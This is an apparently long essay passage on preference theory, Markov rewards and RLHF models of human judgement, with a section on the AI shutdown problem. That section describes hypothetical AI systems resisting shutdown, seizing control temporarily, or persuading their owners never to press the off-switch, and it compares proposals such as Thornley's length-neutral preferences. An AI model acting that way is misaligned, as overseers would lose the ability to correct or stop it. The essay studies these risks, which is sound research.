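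Applicants also preferred having the AI make suggestions and a human decide over having the AI screen people out before a human sees the rest. Only the first system lets a human accept someone the AI would have rejected. But the preference was small, at 3 points, and showed no sign of growing with the error rate.

All these results come from stated choices between imaginary systems. Applicants gave up nothing to get the safeguards, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Participants also couldn't reject both systems or apply elsewhere. On average, they rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5 and their belief that AI hiring was legitimate at 2.85. People who object to a procedure may still put up with it when they need a job.

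A difference in roles may explain why the applicants preferred humans while people in the delegation experiments delegated more readily to AI. The participants in those experiments had the power to decide and were choosing whom to give it to, whereas the job seekers were imagining someone else's decision about them. A manager may be happy to let an AI pick between two candidates and still want a human to read her own application.

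### What no choice can reveal

The lottery experiment shows that many people will pay to choose, but they may be paying for the procedure itself or for an experience, such as feeling proud of deciding or avoiding guilt about shirking a decision. Economists would usually find out which by offering people another choice. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) shows that this can't work when choosing itself affects how people feel.

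They adapt an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin about a woman named Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Call an equal split e and the selfish division, in which she takes everything, s. Norma would love to have all the money, but she would feel guilty about taking it. Her well-being is

U = u(outcome) − [v(most virtuous outcome available) − v(outcome she gets)]

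Here u measures how much she likes an outcome apart from any guilt, and v measures how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is her guilt, which depends on how much more virtuous she could have been. Suppose u(s) = 10, u(e) = 6, v(e) = 8 and v(s) = 0. If she can choose either outcome, then

Choosing e: 6 − (8 − 8) = 6

Choosing s: 10 − (8 − 0) = 2

She chooses the equal split. Now suppose someone else imposes an outcome and she has no alternative. She has nothing to feel guilty about, so she gets the full value of u:

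Someone imposes e: 6

Someone imposes s: 10

Norma is best off if someone imposes the selfish division, although she would never choose it. A government that copied her choices would impose the equal split and leave her with 6 instead of 10.

We might try to find this out by asking Norma whether she wants to divide the money herself or have a third party give it all to her. But if she chooses the third party, she has turned down the chance to share, so she feels as guilty as if she had taken the money directly and ends up with 2. She therefore keeps the decision and splits the money equally, as before.

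Someone with very different feelings could make all the same choices. For example, a generous woman who never feels guilty could have u(e) = 14, u(s) = 10, and v = 0 for both outcomes.

| | Norma | The generous woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses e | 6 | 14 |
| Chooses s | 2 | 10 |
| Someone imposes e | 6 | 14 |
| Someone imposes s | 10 | 10 |

Both women choose e, because a person of this kind always picks the outcome with the highest u + v, and for both women that sum is 14 for e and 10 for s. Their choices reveal the sums but not how much of each comes from u. Yet a government that wanted to help would have to impose different outcomes on them.

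An economist could get around the problem by assuming that people feel guilty only about their final choice. Norma would then feel no guilt about asking the third party to step in, and her request would reveal what she wants. Bernheim and colleagues see no reason to believe this assumption. If choosing a dish from a menu can be emotional, so can choosing the restaurant. They also prove that no number of further choices can test the assumption. To find out whether people have feelings about choosing a restaurant, we would have to give them a choice between sets of restaurants, and they might have feelings about that choice too.

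The same problem affects the experiments on choice autonomy. Suppose a participant would be happy if the experimenter gave her a lottery, but feels lazy when she hands the decision to a stranger. She may pay 50 points to choose, and the experiment will record a positive value of choice, even though she would have been better off if nobody had offered her the decision. Freundt and colleagues accept this limitation. Their price measures how much more a person likes keeping a decision than giving it up once she has it, not whether she is better off for having it.

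### Putting a price on feelings

Bernheim and colleagues propose combining people's choices with reports of their feelings. The reports alone aren't enough, because someone has to decide how much weight each feeling gets. A person who rates her fullness at 3 and her energy at 6 might put her happiness at 4 if she gives fullness twice the weight, or at 5 if she gives energy twice the weight, depending on what she takes "happiness" to mean. The researchers instead infer the weights from her choices, since choosing requires her to weigh her feelings against one another.

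They tested the method on 2,740 people recruited online. In one of seven games, participants could give themselves and a partner $2 each, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. The other games varied how much sharing would cost the participant or how much the partner would gain. Between 32 and 83 percent of participants chose the fairer division, depending on the game. Participants also rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction they felt, or would feel, with each option.

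The researchers then estimated how strongly each feeling predicted the choices. With the other ratings held constant, participants were 39 percentage points more likely to choose an option when its overall satisfaction rating rose from the bottom to the top of the scale, and 13 points less likely when its guilt rating rose by the same amount. Happiness and satisfaction ratings therefore didn't capture everything that influenced people's choices. Weights estimated from another set of games predicted choices in these seven games well.

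Participants also rated their feelings about divisions that a computer had assigned. The researchers applied the same weights to these ratings to put a dollar value on having the computer choose. For the less equal divisions, people were $1.03 better off on average if the computer chose than if they chose the same division themselves, as we would expect if they felt guilty about taking the money. But even with the fairer divisions, they were $0.37 better off when the computer chose.

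In that comparison, participants weren't told what else the computer could have chosen. When the researchers showed other participants the alternatives, the advantage of having the computer decide shrank to $0.17 for the fairer divisions, which was not statistically significant, but was still $0.76 for the less equal ones. Part of the benefit of having the computer decide therefore came from not knowing what else was possible. The rest fits Norma's case, in which a person can enjoy a selfish outcome more when she isn't responsible for it.

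Offering people a way out also made both ways of dividing the money feel worse. In a further set of games, participants could avoid the decision by accepting a payment, and the partner would never learn that they could have shared. Based on how often people accepted, a standard calculation values the game with $2 each or $4 and nothing at $4.11. The ratings of people who had to play it implied $5.01. The choices therefore made the game look less valuable than it was to people who had no way out.

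These findings don't show that people are generally better off without choices. Participants in the lottery experiment chose only for themselves, so they had no partner to feel guilty about. Someone may enjoy choosing her own lottery but dread deciding how much a stranger gets. Participants in the donation experiment often handed the decision to an AI.

The method assumes that the seven ratings capture all the feelings that matter, and that people use the scale in the same way whether they choose or the computer does. The researchers found some support for the first assumption, since allowing for another, unmeasured difference between the options barely changed the weights.

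Bernheim and colleagues' most important assumption is that people care only about their own experiences. They acknowledge that Nozick's experience machine is an objection to this mental-state view. They don't assume that people are selfish, because someone can feel good about a friend's good fortune. But their method has to give the same value to any two procedures that feel the same, such as the coached essay and the secretly ghostwritten one. It therefore can't be used to test whether people value deciding apart from the feeling of deciding.

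A direct test would offer people a choice between deciding and only seeming to decide. In both cases, a participant would pick one of two lotteries that she liked equally. In the first case, the experimenter would carry out her pick. In the second, the experimenter would secretly replace it with a stranger's pick, and she would not remember agreeing to this. If she would pay for her pick to count, neither the lotteries nor the feeling of picking one could explain why.

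Even this test would have Norma's problem. Agreeing to be fooled may feel humiliating, and a participant might pay to avoid that feeling rather than to make the decision. Researchers could instead ask people to judge which of two strangers was better off, one who really made a decision or one who was fooled into thinking they had. The judges would not have to agree to be deceived, but they would also have nothing of their own to give up.

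## Which preferences a reward function can represent

Someone who would pay to have her choice count, even if a fake choice would feel the same, cares about how things happen. If she wants a machine to act on such preferences for her, an engineer has to turn them into a reward for each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that this is always possible, because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences this *reward hypothesis* holds for.

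### Rewards that depend on the past

They begin with someone whose preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Her preferences then have a utility function u, which also covers unfinished histories. An engineer can turn it into rewards by paying the agent whatever each step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far and t is the next step. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because every utility in between is added once and subtracted once.

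Suppose a student values a pass only if she wrote the essay herself. Writing it herself has a utility of 0, and writing it herself and then passing has a utility of 10. If an AI writes it, the utility is 0 whether or not she then passes. The pass therefore earns a reward of 10 if she wrote the essay and 0 if the AI did. These rewards represent her preference exactly, but calculating the reward for the pass requires knowing who wrote the essay days earlier.

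In the worst case, the reward depends on the entire history, which no agent with limited memory can store. Engineers therefore usually use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step.

### The fifth condition

A Markov reward exists only if the person's preferences also meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. The condition concerns how strongly she prefers one history to another, which her choices between lotteries can reveal. If she is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so she prefers A to B as strongly as C to D. Lotteries with uneven chances can show that one preference is, for example, half as strong as another.

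Write t·A for step t followed by history A. The condition requires every possible step t to have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for any histories A and B she is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

A step may therefore make later events matter less, but it must weaken every preference between them in the same proportion and can never reverse one. If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries have even odds, and she doesn't mind which of the two histories the extra step delays.

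The *Markov reward theorem* states that someone's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

with the empty history at 0. To see where the formula comes from, let B be the empty history in the previous equation. That gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A), so the reward for a step is simply the utility of that step on its own.

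The theorem also holds in reverse, so anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) urges designers to check whether the conditions suit their goal. For instance, a designer who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared cannot express this in a reward function, because a reward function either ranks one history above another or rates them equal.

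### A bad day, then a good one

Many people want things to get better over time, as the experiments with dinners and unpleasant aunts found. Suppose a woman would choose a good day over a bad one if she had only one day, but would rather have a bad day followed by a good one than the reverse. Let the rewards be g for a good day and b for a bad one, with g larger than b. With a constant discount factor γ, the two orders are worth

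Bad then good: b + γg

Good then bad: g + γb

The first minus the second is −(1 − γ)(g − b), which is never positive if γ lies between 0 and 1. The two orders tie when γ is 1, but no choice of rewards can make the first total higher than the second.

The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, which can produce the order she wants. In the table, a bad day is worth 2 and a good day 8.

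| | Bad then good | Good then bad |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discount of 0.9 | 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 | 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8 |
| Discount of 1 after a bad day, 0.5 after a good one | 2 + 1 × 8 = 10 | 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 |
| Constant discount of 0.9, bonus of 1 for improving on yesterday | 2 + 0.9 × (8 + 1) = 10.1 | 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8 |

The varying discount gets the order right for an odd reason, which is that each good day halves the weight of everything after it. After ten good days in a row, the rest of her life would matter about a thousandth as much. The discount also fails when b is negative and g is positive, so that a bad day is worse than no day at all, because discounting a bad day that comes second gives the wrong order a higher value.

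The bonus fits her preference more naturally, but it depends on yesterday as well as today. An engineer can make it a Markov reward by including yesterday's quality in the description of today's state.

### Two applicants, one rule

Suppose an employer must judge each of two applicants by either rule A (a work sample) or rule B (an interview). She doesn't mind which rule she uses as long as both applicants face the same one, so she prefers the policies AA and BB to AB and BA. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for judging the first applicant by each rule, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards for the second.

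V(AA) + V(BB) = (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

V(AB) + V(BA) = (a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂)

The two sums contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. If both consistent policies were better than both inconsistent ones, the first sum would be larger. So no rewards for the separate decisions can represent what she wants.

A reward function with a varying discount cannot represent her preferences either. She wants to use the same rule, A or B, for the second applicant as she used for the first. Changing her first decision therefore reverses her preference about the second, which the fifth condition rules out whatever the discount.

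*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the other two policies optimal. In another of the paper's examples, a designer wants a robot on a grid always to move in the same direction, and doesn't care which. Rewards based only on the robot's position and its current move cannot express this preference.

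In the paper, Alice has a task in mind and Bob is an agent who maximises the reward she gives him. Alice can define the task by listing acceptable policies, by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories of a fixed length. For each method, the researchers proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express in some environments.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also presents algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When Alice lists acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one with policies that differ from it by a single action and turns the comparisons into inequalities. In the employer's case, AA beats AB only if a₂ > b₂, and BB beats BA only if b₂ > a₂, so the algorithm would report that there is no solution. But if the reward can take only a fixed number of values,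 the design problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know where Bob will be working.

Abel and colleagues then tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets they sampled had no Markov reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets had one. So the failures aren't limited to carefully constructed cases. But nobody had a reason to want these random sets, so we can't infer from them how often real designers will run into the problem.

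In another of their examples, Alice wants Bob to take a certain action in a state he never reaches. No reward function can distinguish a Bob who would take that action from one who wouldn't. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences at the start, because both versions of Bob produce the same history. But people have preferences of this kind. Whether a patient consented to an operation depends partly on what the surgeon would have done if she had refused, and that never appears in the record of an operation she agreed to.

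### Adding memory

The simplest fix is to include the relevant history in the state. The employer's hiring system needs to record only which rule it used for the first applicant. A reward of 1 for using the same rule again then makes both consistent policies optimal.

Remembering everything would require far more states. With 50 applicants and two rules there are 2⁵⁰ possible histories, or about a quadrillion, and each further applicant doubles the number. An agent that treats every history as a separate state can't apply what it learned from one to another. But most of these histories differ in ways the employer doesn't care about. If she wants everyone to face the same rule and considers all mixtures equally bad, she needs to distinguish only three situations: rule A so far, rule B so far, and already mixed.

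*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general method for finding the smallest sufficient memory over a fixed number of periods. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step they share. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, no smaller memory would allow step-by-step evaluation of the person's preferences. Utility doesn't have to be a sum of rewards, but the method requires the person's preferences between whole lives, including lives with different pasts, and collecting those would be a large task.

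A *reward machine* is a practical way to store this kind of memory. It consists of a small set of nodes, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each event at each node. The employer's machine needs a starting node and one for each of the three situations. Using rule A at the "rule A so far" node earns a reward, while using rule B there earns nothing and moves the machine to "already mixed". The rewards are Markov as long as the state includes the current node.

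Engineers usually write reward machines by hand, which is slow and easy to get wrong. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer them from behaviour without seeing rewards or being told which events matter. If an agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. With enough such differences, they can find a machine that would produce the same behaviour, though other machines may produce it too.

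The researchers proved that it is enough to know how the agent behaves after sequences of states up to a maximum length. That length is the number of states multiplied by the square of the largest number of nodes the machine might have. For a robot with 100 possible positions and a machine with at most four nodes, it is 100 × 4² = 1,600 steps. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers also developed a method that requires only extensions of selected sequences. They assume that the agent behaves optimally for the hidden machine, apart from some deliberate randomness, so it would be harder to learn from people who forget which rule they used last week.

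### Goals that one number cannot hold

Some goals violate the original four conditions, so remembering more won't help. Suppose a firm wants the most profitable hiring system that wrongly rejects at most 15 percent of qualified applicants on average. System P earns 5 and wrongly rejects 20 percent, while system Q earns 3 and wrongly rejects 10 percent. The firm prefers Q because P exceeds the limit. Now suppose the firm will toss a coin and, if it lands tails, use system R, which earns nothing and wrongly rejects 4 percent. Using P on heads gives an expected profit of 2.5 and an average error rate of 12 percent. Using Q on heads gives an expected profit of 1.5 and an average error rate of 7 percent. Both plans are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the more profitable one, which uses P. Adding the same chance of R to both options has reversed the firm's preference, which violates independence.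 Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained goals in general.

Other goals have a strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers outcomes so bad that no gain could justify any increase in their probability. This violates continuity, since no lottery that includes such an outcome is as good as an ordinary outcome. The paper shows that if preferences meet the other conditions, a reward with several numbers can represent them. The agent compares totals of the first number and looks at the second only if the first totals are equal. It would choose a plan with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster and a profit of 100 over one with a 0.2 percent chance and a profit of a million.

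The drawback of ranked objectives is that two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a tiny difference in estimated danger may decide between them. Some earlier methods make this less likely by allowing a little slack in the first objective. Ranked objectives don't solve the employer's problem either. Shakerinava and colleagues still assume that past events never change preferences about the future, so she would need memory as well.

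### When every behaviour fits

If rewards can depend on the whole history, they can represent any preference that meets the four conditions. But a theory that allows so many preferences may fail to predict anything.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that agents who don't choose as if they had a utility function end up worse off by their own standards, like a restaurant customer who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another. If capable agents avoid such waste, we might expect advanced AI to act as if it were maximising a utility function, and to pursue its goals relentlessly.

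Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that anything an agent does maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other history. Even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function, as Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Paying to end up where one started isn't necessarily a waste either. In AI Impacts' example, an airline passenger pays to leave home and pays again to come back, but she gets the holiday she wanted.

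In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes which preferences a utility function can represent and, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, doesn't mention agents losing money. To show that people who violate the theorem's conditions will lose out, we need a separate argument about the trades they would accept, and that argument has to assume what they care about.

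Any fixed rule for what to do in each state maximises some Markov reward. For example, a robot that turns left at every junction maximises a reward of 1 for each left turn. The employer's preference had no Markov reward because it ranked both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. If we only saw her use rule A for both applicants, we could easily find a reward that fitted her behaviour.

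The theory rules out some behavior when the same utility function also has to predict choices in new situations. Suppose the restaurant lets customers swap pizzas at a machine for the same one-cent fee. The customer should stop swapping if she was paying to make the waiter run, as Steven Byrnes suggested, but continue if her preferences among pizzas are circular. In a later exchange, Shah agreed that expected utility theory does rule things out if we know what an agent would do in every situation, including those it never meets. He still thought that an argument for danger from AI needed further assumptions about the world or the goals of AI systems.

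### Future states and other preferences

Byrnes divides preferences by what they depend on. An agent with preferences about *future states* judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan is finished, usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens while the agent carries out the plan.

Byrnes wants to build AI systems that people can switch off. Such a system wouldn't disable its off-switch, press it itself, or talk its owners out of using it, and it would repair the switch if it broke. He doubts that preferences about future states alone can produce this behaviour. An AI could satisfy a preference for humans to end up in control by taking control from them now and returning it in a century, but doing so would violate a preference for humans to remain in control.

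Byrnes sketches an AI that scores each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the scores. He presents this as a research direction and admits that the idea of control might break down in unfamiliar circumstances.

One commenter objected that a preference for remaining in control is also about future states: the states at every future moment. Those states make up a trajectory, so this is partly a disagreement about words, but it matters how the moments are combined. A Markov reward of 1 for every hour in which humans are in control would let an AI take over for a day to secure a longer period of human control later. To treat any loss of control as a failure, the AI has to remember whether one has occurred.

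Another commenter pointed out that states contain records. If an incorruptible logbook lists everything that happens, an AI that cares only about the logbook's contents in 2050 has to care about the whole history. Byrnes replied that an AI able to alter the logbook would do that instead, and that with a perfect logbook it is more natural to say the AI cares about histories.

A third objection was that being able to switch an AI off depends on what would happen if someone tried. An AI whose only preference is for histories in which it shuts down whenever someone presses the button could persuade its owners never to press it. The persuasion would then be the only thing wrong with the history. Byrnes would count manipulation against a plan, and he says his idea of control involves causes and hypothetical cases. Critics asked him to define it mathematically, because a powerful AI might find plans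 that fit a vague idea without leaving anyone in control. He answered that nobody knows how to formalise such ideas, although people easily use similar ones, such as "going to the football game".

### Comparing only lives of the same length

In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a way to avoid defining control: train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown. Given two runs of the same length, an agent might prefer one with five paperclips to one with three, but it would have no preference between either of them and a shorter run with one.

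This is different from considering them equally good. If the short run were exactly as good as both long runs, the long runs would be equally good. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, and neither a utility function nor a Markov reward can represent them. Thornley chose incompleteness because he had proved that, under some otherwise plausible conditions, an agent with complete preferences will nearly always want either to prevent or to cause its shutdown.

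Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent would choose at random between two trajectories. Such an agent's choice about whether to resist shutdown need not be random, because an agent in the real world can rarely be certain when its run will end. Both resisting and cooperating leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. In Thornley's example, an agent that resists loses one paperclip but makes a long run much more likely.

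| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Long run | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. At each length, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip, so the agent allows it. This also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares such an agent to a customer with no preference between ice cream flavours, who has no reason to bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one for her.

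The argument covers only cases where resisting shutdown uses resources. An agent might build a factory on top of its off-switch because that is the best place for a factory, and people would then need other ways to shut it down. It might also treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect more paperclips from a long run if it resisted. Thornley thinks an agent that reasoned this way would put few resources into resisting and would rarely succeed.

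To train such an agent, Thornley and his collaborators reduce its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and they hide its earlier choices from it so that it learns to choose lengths at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins on small grids. The agents scored close to the maximum both for choosing evenly between lengths and for collecting coins in the time they had.

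Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better, because a useful agent can do more good in them. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and lets it collect 100. An ordinary agent will press the button and collect 100, while one trained to be neutral about length will press it half the time and collect 50.5 on average. The neutral agent still scores perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by useful. The neutral agent would also refuse to spend one coin on a repair whose only effect was to make a long run more likely.

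Thorstad suspects that the loss is unnecessary, because an agent can care about whether someone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but prefers dropping it once told to. Similarly, an agent that respects human wishes could be indifferent to its off-switch until it is asked to stop, and then prefer histories in which it complies. Thornley agrees that developers should try to train agents to want what people want and to avoid resisting shutdown. He offers neutrality about length as a third line of defence in case both attempts fail, since the length of a run, unlike what counts as resistance, doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

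## Do people who compare behaviour judge results or decisions?

Engineers who want an AI system to act on complicated human preferences often learn the reward function from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. They show people two short clips of behaviour, such as two drives by a simulated car, and ask which they prefer. After many comparisons, a program looks for the reward function that best fits the answers. This is a common form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers of language models also use it, asking people to compare two replies to the same prompt.

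The program needs an assumption about what people are comparing. The usual one is that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected during the clip. If the two totals are R₁ and R₂, then

Probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Two behaviours with equal total rewards each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred, while a behaviour whose total is 2 higher has an 88 percent probability. The program starts with a guess at the reward for each step, then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the same formula to language models, with one score for each whole reply.

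Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge behaviour by how far each action falls short of the best one available. They call this shortfall *regret*, a technical term that doesn't refer to the emotion. Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) the highest expected total reward if action a is taken first in s.

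Regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁))

A clip made up entirely of best actions has a regret of 0. If chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

Regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

The regret model therefore accounts for where a clip begins and where the agent ends up, which partial return ignores. In tasks that don't involve chance, the two models agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. This is one reason to show people whole runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters who compare whole runs, because labelling short clips by partial return doesn't match how people judge them.

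### The wall and the lottery ticket

In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first clip ends before any crash, so its partial return is 0, while the second clip's is −5. The partial return model therefore predicts that over 99 percent of people will prefer the first clip, even though its car is about to crash.

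First car's regret: 0 − (0 − 50) = 50

Second car's regret: −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0

The first car could have stayed safe, but now it can't avoid losing 50. The second car lost 5, which was the least it could have lost. The regret model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the second car.

In the other telling case, a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of paying $100, so buying one loses a dollar on average. A clip of someone buying a ticket that wins has a partial return of 98, compared with 0 for a clip of someone keeping her money. But the buyer's regret is 1 whether or not she wins, so the regret model predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer the clip of the person who kept her money.

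Partial return thus measures results, while regret measures the quality of decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a third measure between these two, called *change in expected return*. It adds the rewards in the clip to the change in the reward the agent can expect afterwards, and it includes the effects of good and bad luck along the way.

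| What people judge | Preferred car | Preferred lottery clip |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The one heading for the wall | The winning ticket |
| Change in expected return | The one that escapes | The winning ticket |
| Regret | The one that escapes | No ticket |

Only the lottery separates judging decisions from judging results with some foresight.

Even regret measures a decision by its expected rewards. Someone whose answers fit the regret model perfectly may care only about results, and may praise good decisions because they usually lead to good results. If she wants the passenger to choose the route, even when the car would have taken the same one anyway, the model can represent that preference only if the rewards depend on who chooses.

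### Delivering parcels among sheep

To find out which model fits real answers, Knox and colleagues taught 143 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ended the trip. They lost 1 point for each move, or 2 on brick. They gained 1 point for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and told people to aim for the best financial result.

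After practice drives, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. They then dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

The researchers scored each model by its average *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the answers people gave. Guessing 50 percent every time scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave a typical answer a probability of roughly 54 and 57 percent, respectively. The regret model predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

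A second analysis showed that people consider more than the rewards in the clip. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, they tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best driving under each one. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's driving still scored slightly higher in nearly every case. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's performance. Without them, that model produced driving worse than random moves.

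The experiment provides limited evidence about people in general. The researchers excluded 65 percent of the participants, and those who remained understood the game well, which favours a model that assumes people can recognise a good move. More importantly, nothing in the game happened by chance, so regret and change in expected return are the same quantity. We therefore can't tell from the results whether people would praise a sensible decision that turned out badly.

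### Mistaking decisions for rewards

*SP3O* (2026), which proposes a compromise between the two models, points out that most programs still assume partial return. If people's answers depend on regret, these programs have been treating judgements of decisions as judgements of reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

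The program still finds step scores that explain the answers, but each score is the step's regret with a minus sign, known as the *optimal advantage*. The best move in any situation scores 0, and a wrong turn that wastes four points scores −4.

Using these scores as rewards is often harmless. An agent's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the agent takes a best action at every step, so the agent learns to behave as it would with the true rewards. It can also learn faster, because it loses points as soon as it makes a mistake instead of finding out at the end of the trip.

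Errors in the learned scores cause the trouble. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding 0.1 to every step's score changes neither the difference between their totals nor the predicted answers, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. If the van's best moves score +0.1, it can earn points for ever by driving in circles and never deliver the parcel. If they score −0.1, it will finish as soon as possible, which is fine for deliveries but bad for a night patrol.

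Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare an agent that used the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two agents performed differently in 75 simulations. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task should end and whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total. The scores moved closer to their correct values when the researchers added clips that continue after the task is over, with a reward of 0 for every further step.

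The mistake could also matter if the roads change. If a bridge closes, a penalty of 1 point per move and a reward of 50 for arriving are still right, but a score of 0 for turning towards the bridge is not, because it was right only while the bridge was the best way across.

Answers about results are also incomplete, because they can't show whether a risk is worth taking. In another of the 2022 paper's examples, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges only results, and never makes a mistake, will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her answers will be the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the same problem by asking about lotteries instead of sure outcomes. Someone who judges decisions will prefer the safe action when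 the prize is 9 and the risky one when it is 11. But she is indifferent between winning and losing after the same decision, so her answers don't show that winning is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer.

### Changing the question

That suggestion assumes that people can give either kind of answer on request. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game. Everyone first learned the same rewards. The researchers then tried to change how people used those rewards to compare clips, without changing what they valued. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these measures before they started. A third group had no special training but answered a differently worded question.

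| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figures on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate them | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

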